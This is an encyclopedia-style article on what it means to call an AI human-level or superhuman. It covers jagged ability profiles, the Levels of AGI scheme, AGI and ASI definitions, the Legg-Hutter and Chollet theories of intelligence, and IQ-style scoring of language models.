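# Comparing AI Intelligence with Human Intelligence

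## What is claimed when an AI is called human-level or superhuman

Comparing artificial with human intelligence means comparing what computer systems and people can do on mental tasks, from proving theorems to learning an unfamiliar game. Researchers and companies tend to summarize the result as "human-level" or "superhuman". These terms alone don't specify which people and tasks the comparison covers, or what help either side may use.

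This vagueness matters because AI systems' abilities are so uneven. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, while human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. This is a trade-press account of a very recent result, so some caution is in order, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists other AI work in research mathematics, including hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Yet if a user spends an hour teaching such a system the filing rules of a small office, it will start the next week without them unless other software has saved notes and supplies them again.

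The reason lies in how these systems work. Most have a language model at their core, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word fragment is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an automatic procedure runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. Later rounds of training adjust them to favor helpful answers and correct solutions. After training, the numbers normally stay fixed. The model can still pick up a new rule from the text of a conversation, but it loses the rule once that text is no longer part of its input.

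Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new knowledge after training has ended. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, counts it among the problems researchers still have to solve, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the absence of continual learning "amnesia" and warn that letting a model look things up in stored documents can hide the gap without closing it.

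### Four readings of "as intelligent as a human"

Is a system like that as intelligent as a human? The question has at least four readings.

- The single-task claim: the AI beats a stated group of people at one stated task.
- The average claim: the AI beats people on a weighted average of many tasks or abilities.
- The every-ability claim: the AI matches or beats people at every ability on a list, with no weak spot.
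- The learning claim: the AI picks up new skills at least as well as people do from the same experience.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart. The scores below are percentages on imaginary tests.

| Task | Invented AI | Median adult | Top specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Recalling facts | 98 | 40 | 80 |
| Writing a short report | 85 | 55 | 90 |
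| Reading a cluttered diagram | 45 | 85 | 97 |
| Following last week's instructions | 10 | 75 | 95 |
| Unfamiliar game, first attempt | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Same game, after an hour's practice | 35 | 70 | 90 |

The AI beats even the top specialist on theorems, so a single-task claim holds, and one could fairly call the system superhuman at that task. But this standard is easy to meet. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) points out that Google's search engine has beaten any single person at recalling facts for at least a decade, and that Excel does the same for complex financial sums, yet no one considers either a general intelligence.

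The average claim also holds, at least against the median adult, because the AI averages 66.6 over the first five tasks and the adult averages 52. But this result depends on counting all five tasks equally. If the diagram and the instructions count double, the AI's average drops to 55.4 and the adult's rises to 60. Anyone who makes an average claim has chosen weights, and that choice can determine whether the claim holds.

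The claim about every ability fails because the AI is far behind on diagrams and on last week's instructions. The claim about learning also fails, because after the same hour of practice the adult has gained 40 points and the AI 5. Some definitions of AGI center on learning. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions, including Murray Shanahan's, which requires a system that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can. High scores on tasks a system already knows do not show whether it meets that requirement.

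The claim that an AI is at human level in every ability is stricter than it looks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and proposes an ability profile that scores each faculty separately instead of giving a single total. It describes a system above the human median on all ten as able to match at least half of the people in the sample, but most of those people would not be above the median on all ten themselves. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the share, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair and bell-curve scores, it would be about one in eleven. Ordinary people have weak spots, but they rarely have a gap as large as the invented AI's scores of 10 and 95 out of 100.

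### What "jagged" means

A profile with strengths far above the human level and weaknesses far below it is usually called "jagged". *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 experiment with management consultants, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between the tasks AI does easily and similar-looking tasks it cannot do. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence", giving the example that leading models could solve complex math problems but still get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger.

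People are uneven too, so jaggedness must mean more than unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore measure a model against the human pattern. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average). The resulting z-score is 0 for average human performance and 1 for one standard deviation above it. They cap it at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result does not outweigh the rest. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across tasks. A model that is equally far above people on every task scores zero and counts as smooth.

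They apply the method to two Google models. On AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, so the claim about average ability is true of this model, but the claim about every ability is false. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

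Two tasks provide only weak evidence, and they are meant only as an illustration. An individual person would usually score above zero on this index too, so judging how unusual a model is requires comparing its score with the spread of scores among people.

Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly read a diagram, but jaggedness makes this kind of inference unreliable for AI. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how AI performance carries over between tasks are badly wrong because AI lacks some of the abilities behind human performance. Competent adults also notice their weaknesses and work around them, as a student does after a bad grade. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI failures are often hard to predict because a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident error, so a model that is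 very good on average may still be hard to use productively.

The best models no longer typically make mistakes like the 9.11 one. Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the 2023 experiment, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He found that the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they no longer involved simple errors or invented facts. He still thought the AI fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

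### Which people, which tasks, under what conditions

The two z-scores in the Gemini example use different reference groups, meaning the people an AI is compared with. The mathematics score compares Gemini with entrants to AIME, an invitational contest open only to students who did well in an earlier round. The paper treats these entrants as experts. The puzzle scores compare Gemini with people in general. If Gemini were compared with all adults in mathematics too, its mathematics score would be far higher and its profile more jagged.

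Public claims are often much looser than this. After the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The term usually means AI at about human level across mental tasks. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, so there is little in their claims to agree or disagree with.

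Calling an AI human-level or superhuman first requires choosing which people to compare it with. Fletcher and Vu Khan compare company definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", Google's definition refers to AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's refers to matching human performance at all tasks. In each, "human" could mean the best person at each task, a random person, or the average. Burnell and colleagues are more specific, proposing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The scores of such a sample on the test the AI took form a human baseline, which depends a good deal on how researchers recruit and test the people.

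The choice of tasks can matter just as much. OpenAI's wording may leave out abilities with no clear market price, such as some artistic creativity. Mollick's working definition of AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

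An AI's score also depends on the conditions of the test. A model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. AGI Society reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the system must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal for itself. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Either could be called the AI's score. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on the harness. They also want people to have the same tools, but some tests would then no longer measure what they were meant to. For example, a test of historical knowledge doesn't measure memory if both sides can search the internet. Time is another condition,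 since a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that needs six hours.

### The Levels of AGI

The best-known attempt to define these choices is the Levels of AGI scheme of Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. It separates two qualities that the word "intelligent" combines: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. Narrow ability is skill at one kind of task, and general ability is competence across many kinds, including unfamiliar ones. A system's rating does not depend on how it gets its results or whether it is conscious, and the system does not need a body.

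| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online piecework by people |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT (2023) |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none listed |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none listed |
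| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none listed |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none listed |

"Levels of AGI" describes its placings as approximate, and they date from 2023, so cells that were empty then may not be empty now. The thresholds are less dated. From level 2 upward, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A test of written English, for example, compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a general level, a system must meet the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. This standard falls between the average claim and the every-ability claim, because a high score in chess cannot offset a failure in reading, but a system can fail a few tasks and still qualify. The paper suggests that the required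 share of tasks will be very high, though probably not 100%, and leaves both the exact share and the list of tasks open.

That is a large gap, because a scheme without a task list cannot classify a borderline system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) raise another objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, explains that they criticize treating generality as either "narrow" or "general" and propose five grades instead. This seems right, because a system that handles half of all mental tasks differs both from one that only plays chess and from one that handles nearly everything.

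### Google DeepMind's AGI and ASI

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a second threshold above AGI for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly matching the median individual on most cognitive tasks, which they equate with the "Competent" level. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

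The match with the older scheme is not exact, because "Competent" in that scheme means the median of skilled adults, whereas the 2026 report uses the median performance of today's humans. The difference is small for everyday reading but very large for programming, since the median adult, unlike the median programmer, cannot write a working program.

Definitions of ASI differ more sharply. In the Levels scheme, it means a general system that outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Even 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years over the decade, and a system ten times faster would have to do better in about one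 year. They would place a system that is only at expert level in every field between AGI and ASI, although they grant that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence. They keep the definitions informal because they treat intelligence as a continuum, with an underlying formal measure that averages performance over all computable tasks.

The 2010 date fixes the human level, which otherwise rises as people's tools, textbooks and training improve. A chess player who may consult Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, plays about as well as Stockfish, so "superhuman at chess" could mean better than the player alone or better than the player with the program. The Levels paper raises the same problem with self-driving cars, where the informative comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. Without the 2010 limit on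 technology, people could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it.

It also makes the bar impossible to test directly, since nobody can run the human side of the contest. The authors considered an alternative without a date, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people helping. They set it aside because it could put the bar much higher, if people using AI can keep adding something far into the superhuman range. It also invites the mistaken conclusion that people would then be obsolete, when they would still be needed to get results people find worthwhile from the system.

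## Theories that put people and machines on one scale

The continuum that Genewein and colleagues describe rests on a formal measure that two of them, Legg and Hutter, devised almost twenty years ago. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter set out to define intelligence for anything that can act, whether a person, a dog or a program. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives a good reason to want such a definition: "more intelligent" should mean the same when we compare two people as when we compare a person with an AI. Otherwise the two comparisons use different concepts and have no common scale.

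### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. With biased coins, another guess may win more often. Nobody tells the agent the rules, but a good agent will work out the better guess from the results. The measure requires that total reward in any environment never exceed 1. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward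 it can expect to collect there, a number between 0 and 1.

The measure covers every environment whose behavior a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct.

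Simplicity then needs a number too. The complexity of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the weight: 10 bits give 1/1,024, and 20 bits give about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence is the sum, over all computable environments, of weight times score:

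Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is its complexity and V(π, μ) is the agent's score in it.

Specialized systems score poorly on this scale. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score little in any other. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program would outscore it by keeping a table of which actions brought reward after which observations. Strong performance on a single task is therefore very weak evidence of universal intelligence.

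Nobody can calculate the sum, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general method for telling which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are. A practical test would have to sample environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does something similar for letter sequences, rating "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) at complexity 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) at complexity 12. According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the C-Test got intuitively reasonable results, but test-takers only predict sequences and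 never act on anything.

Legg and Hutter's measure puts people and machines on one scale only in principle, because they don't know where a person would come on the full scale. They expect people to do well in very simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialized for signals from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score higher than people.

At the top of the scale is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. By construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues put it (as "Universal AI") at the end of their continuum. It cannot be built, because it relies on the same uncomputable complexities. Even if it could, it would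 not be the best agent for every purpose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of our world do better in it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### The ranking depends on the reference machine

A pattern that takes a short program on one machine may take a longer one on another. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. When complexities run to thousands of bits, that change hardly matters. But the Legg-Hutter measure puts complexity in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

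An invented example with three environments shows how this affects a ranking. Agent H does well in the first and agent M in the third.

| Environment | H's score | M's score | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

H totals 0.71 and M totals 0.51 with machine A's weights, but switching to machine B's weights changes the totals to 0.43 for H and 0.71 for M, even though the agents are the same. A less unusual machine could also reverse the ranking. M would be ahead if the shortest program for environment 1 were two bits longer than on machine A and the one for environment 3 were two bits shorter.

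Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be extreme. For an AIXI built on a given reference machine, there is an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any computable behavior, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine under which it counts as almost maximally intelligent. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely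 subjective".

They regard the machines in these proofs as unnatural. The obvious way to exclude them is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard one, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine. An earlier attempt to identify a natural machine mathematically also failed. The proofs therefore show that the theory doesn't guarantee agreement between sensible reference machines about people and AI systems, though they don't show that such machines actually disagree.

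Leike and Hutter also ruled out a comparison without weights, in which one agent must do at least as well as another in every environment. For any two agents that eventually act differently, there is an environment that treats both the same until that moment, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. So over all computable environments, no agent can be at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. The claim that one agent is at least as good as another at every ability becomes possible only when someone restricts the list of tasks.

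So the Legg-Hutter measure is a claim about average performance, extended to all computable environments. Like the invented table of seven tasks, it needs a choice of weights, and the choice to give simple environments more weight is open to challenge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

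### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by how well it performs, regardless of how it does so. They would call it intelligent even if it succeeded by looking up answers in an impossibly large table. The AI researcher François Chollet takes the opposite view. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system gains new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

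Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because either can produce skill without intelligence. Engineers can write the knowledge in by hand, as they did for Deep Blue, or supply so much data that it includes something close to every situation the system will face. He describes a program that stores past situations and, in a new one, copies the action that worked in the nearest match. With enough samples it could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling anything really new. He also cites OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play in the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players in a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

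On this definition, a system that knows a great deal but learns slowly is highly skilled but not very intelligent. The invented AI of the previous section is an example, since it knew far more facts than the adult but gained much less from an hour's practice at an unfamiliar game. Its knowledge does not make up for that, and any knowledge relevant to the game even counts against it, because it gained so little despite a head start. Legg and Hutter would give it credit for the same knowledge wherever that earned reward. A young child, who knows little but learns fast, is the reverse case, and psychologists disagreed about whether to call children more or less intelligent than adults long before the question arose for AI.

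The two definitions are more similar than this suggests, because Legg and Hutter's agents start without knowing their environment and lose reward while they learn. The main difference is whether an agent's prior knowledge counts toward its intelligence or is discounted.

It is hard to discount prior knowledge and experience fairly when comparing people with machines. A person starts with whatever evolution built into the brain and then has decades of sights, conversations and schooling. A language model starts with almost no built-in knowledge and trains on more text than anyone could read. There is no agreed way to weigh millions of years of evolution against trillions of words. In practice, Chollet recommends using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and avoiding tasks that rely on knowledge only people acquire or on advantages only machines have, such as fast reactions.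 His ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea. In 2019 he also judged that the neural networks of the day could generalize only to situations close to their training data, but he was assessing systems like OpenAI Five, and his conclusion does not automatically apply to current models.

Learning efficiency may not be all there is to intelligence, either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes it as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. This seems right, since an experienced judge who has become slow to learn new software has not obviously become less intelligent about law.

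### Are people general at all?

Both theories treat generality as a matter of degree, and Chollet thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and argue that people are not general in any meaningful way. In their view, evolution made us good at what survival required, and we mistake that for generality because we can't see our own blind spots.

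Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

The chess example is accurate, but it concerns how well people do a task, whereas generality is about how many tasks they can do. Carlsen could also learn to drive, cook or read a contract, which a chess program could not. Legg and Hutter used chess to argue nearly the opposite, that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Carlsen's losses do show that human ability has a low ceiling in some areas, which matters for claims about "superhuman" AI but doesn't make people narrow.

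Their more theoretical argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It holds that any two methods of search or optimization do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts the same. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and must predict a fourth, and all 16 four-digit strings are equally likely. The rules "repeat the last digit" and "switch to the other digit" are each right for 8 of the strings. So is every other rule, because each three-digit beginning is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. But if the fourth digit matches the third 80% of the time, the first rule is right 80% of the time and the second only 20%.

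The no-free-lunch theorem depends entirely on counting all problems equally, in which case a person, AIXI and a random guesser would tie. It therefore can't show that people are narrower than machines. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure gives more weight to simple environments. Chollet makes a related point about the universe, whose physical laws make some problems far more common than others.

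It does establish a weaker point, that a learner beats chance only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so a specialist will outperform it. This would follow if each task needed its own share, but accounting and physics both use arithmetic, and learning one can help with the other. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, though it can also hurt when tasks compete for the same capacity. How much performance a system loses by taking on more tasks is therefore an empirical question.

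Before the paper appeared, LeCun had argued publicly that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the objection, the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable.

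The authors reply that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say people have neither. Even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

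The two sides' strongest-sounding points, Turing equivalence and the "tiny sliver," don't help much in comparing people and AI. Nearly every computer is equivalent to a Turing machine apart from its limited memory, including 1980s home computers, which nobody thinks were as general as a person. The "tiny sliver" applies just as widely. A typical yes-or-no rule that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts can't be described more briefly than by a table of about 10^30 entries, more than all the world's computers could store. Any physical system, including any future AI, can represent only a negligible share of such rules, so this limit doesn't separate people from machines.

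The useful disagreement is over which tasks to count. Hassabis counts the things people have managed to learn, from farming to quantum physics, and across that range people are clearly general compared with a chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues consider a far larger set of tasks, of which human concerns are a small part, though their own proposal does not use the whole set. They want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, so it is a demanding form of the learning claim. They leave open what counts as useful, and deciding that is again a choice about how to weight tasks. They also reject human performance as the anchor for benchmarks, but showing that a system exceeds people at a task requires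 a human baseline for it.

### Is "human-level" only a social comparison?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues that the term "human-level" names "a sociological comparison" rather than a formal property, partly because it does not specify which people, tasks or conditions are meant. He adds that matching even a representative sample of people would not amount to generality, since people fail at large-scale arithmetic and owe much of their skill to familiar surroundings. In his framework, a system can count as AGI only relative to a stated set of tasks, a probability for each task, a performance measure and a limit on resources.

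Two of his theorems are meant to show how much depends on the task probabilities, and both prove less than their wording suggests. The first says that the same system can be AGI under one set of probabilities and not under another. He proves it by putting all the probability on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. This is valid, as the example of H and M is, but a world with a single task is an odd place to test for generality. The second says that arbitrarily small shifts in probability can make a system lose its AGI status, but his proof needs a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. A small shift is enough only if the system is already close to that limit. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks and currently fails on almost none, about 5% of the probability would have to move onto its failures before it lost the status.

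Majumdar's complaint about the bare phrase "human-level" still stands, but a comparison with people can be exact once somebody specifies what the phrase leaves open. "Taller than the median Dutch adult" is a comparison with a social group, and anyone can check it by measuring and surveying heights. Majumdar's framework allows the same kind of comparison because it includes performance thresholds that he leaves unspecified. If each threshold is set at the median score of a stated sample of adults who work under the same time limit, "human-level" becomes a formal property by his rules. It would be relative to that sample and those tasks, just as the Legg-Hutter score is relative to the choice of reference machine.

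## Intelligence tests made for people and given to AI

Published intelligence tests allow a more precise comparison than the phrase "human-level" because they have fixed tasks, rules for giving and marking them, and results from a stated sample of people. In recent years, researchers have given several of these tests to AI systems, so they can report that a model did better than 98% of adults on one part of a test and worse than 99% on another. These scores may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

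### How a test produces a score

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the test psychologists use most often with adults. Its fourth edition, the WAIS-IV, has ten main subtests, which cover verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. An examiner may ask how a kite and an airplane are alike, read out digits for the person to repeat, show a pattern with a piece missing, or time how fast the person copies symbols.

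Each question or puzzle is called an item, and the items in a subtest get progressively harder. In some subtests, an answer is either right or wrong. In others, the examiner can give 0, 1 or 2 points, as *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015) describes for a test for young children. The points add up to a raw score, which means little without knowing how other people did, so the publisher first gives the test to a large, representative sample. Those results, called norms, are used to convert a raw score into a position among people. Scores on a single subtest are scaled to an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Scores for a group of subtests, and the full-scale IQ, have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, a score of 115 is higher than those of about 84% of people, and a score of 130 is higher than those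 of about 98%.

An IQ is therefore a rank within a group, and the method gives no reason to think that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which gave the WAIS-IV to younger and older people, notes that the full-scale IQ compares people with others their own age, whereas raw scores do not. If a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old copy the same number of symbols, the 70-year-old gets the higher age-adjusted score.

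Most modern intelligence tests draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built it with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Suppose people who remember digits well usually remember letters well too, but are only slightly more likely than others to be good at rotating shapes in their heads. Then the two memory tests probably measure a shared ability that the shape test mostly doesn't.

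The resulting map has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking a name to a face. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and visual processing. The top layer is the general factor, which reflects the fact that people who score high on one ability tend to score high on the others. These groupings describe how people differ from one another, and AI systems may differ from one another in other ways.

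### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. The paper derives ten broad abilities from CHC theory and makes each worth 10% of the total score, so a score of 100% means AGI.

The paper describes tasks for each ability but does not prescribe a single exam, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Some tasks have explicit pass marks. Full marks for science require the top grade in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. That grade often puts a student in about the top fifth of those who take the exam. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a model must correctly answer more than 85% of a set of questions about everyday physical situations and more than 80% of a set about everyday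 morality, without searching the internet. There is no partial credit, so a model with 84% on the first set gets no points. Other tasks come only with examples, and the paper acknowledges that different graders may give different scores. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little, though differences in grading could hardly explain a gap of 30.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

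| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding hidden rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | invented facts, some kinds of fluency |
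| Vision | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, scanning, part of perception |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything but reading, writing and simple sums |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The zero for memory storage reflects the lack of continual learning described earlier. The tasks include remembering what a user said the day before and applying a correction to later work.

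A score of 100% is harder to reach than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for knowledge alone require top exam grades in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, as well as common sense and knowledge of culture. The authors say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. The pass marks come from various exams and datasets, each taken by different people, so they don't show what a median adult would score in total. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it has 57% of an ordinary person's ability.

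The score is also old for this field. In August 2026 the project's website listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI and its competitors had already released several stronger models. Some of the gaps in the table may have closed since, and newer tests, described below, suggest that the vision gap has narrowed.

### Ways of adding up a profile

In the terms used earlier, this paper's definition of AGI is a claim about every ability, since a system reaches 100% only with full marks on all ten. Any lower total is an average that depends on the method of averaging.

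GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The arithmetic mean is 57%. The median is 50%, halfway between the two middle scores, 40% and 60%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero.

Each total treats weaknesses differently. The arithmetic mean lets a strength in one ability make up fully for a weakness in another, so ten more points in reading would offset ten fewer in memory. The geometric mean allows this only in part, and a complete failure on one ability wipes out everything else. A formula known as the generalized mean covers both cases:

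M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and negative values of p penalize low scores even more. A published alternative to the AGI score averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of using a single value. It gives GPT-5 about 24% and GPT-4 about 7%, using a slightly different set of scores in which GPT-5's mean was 58%.

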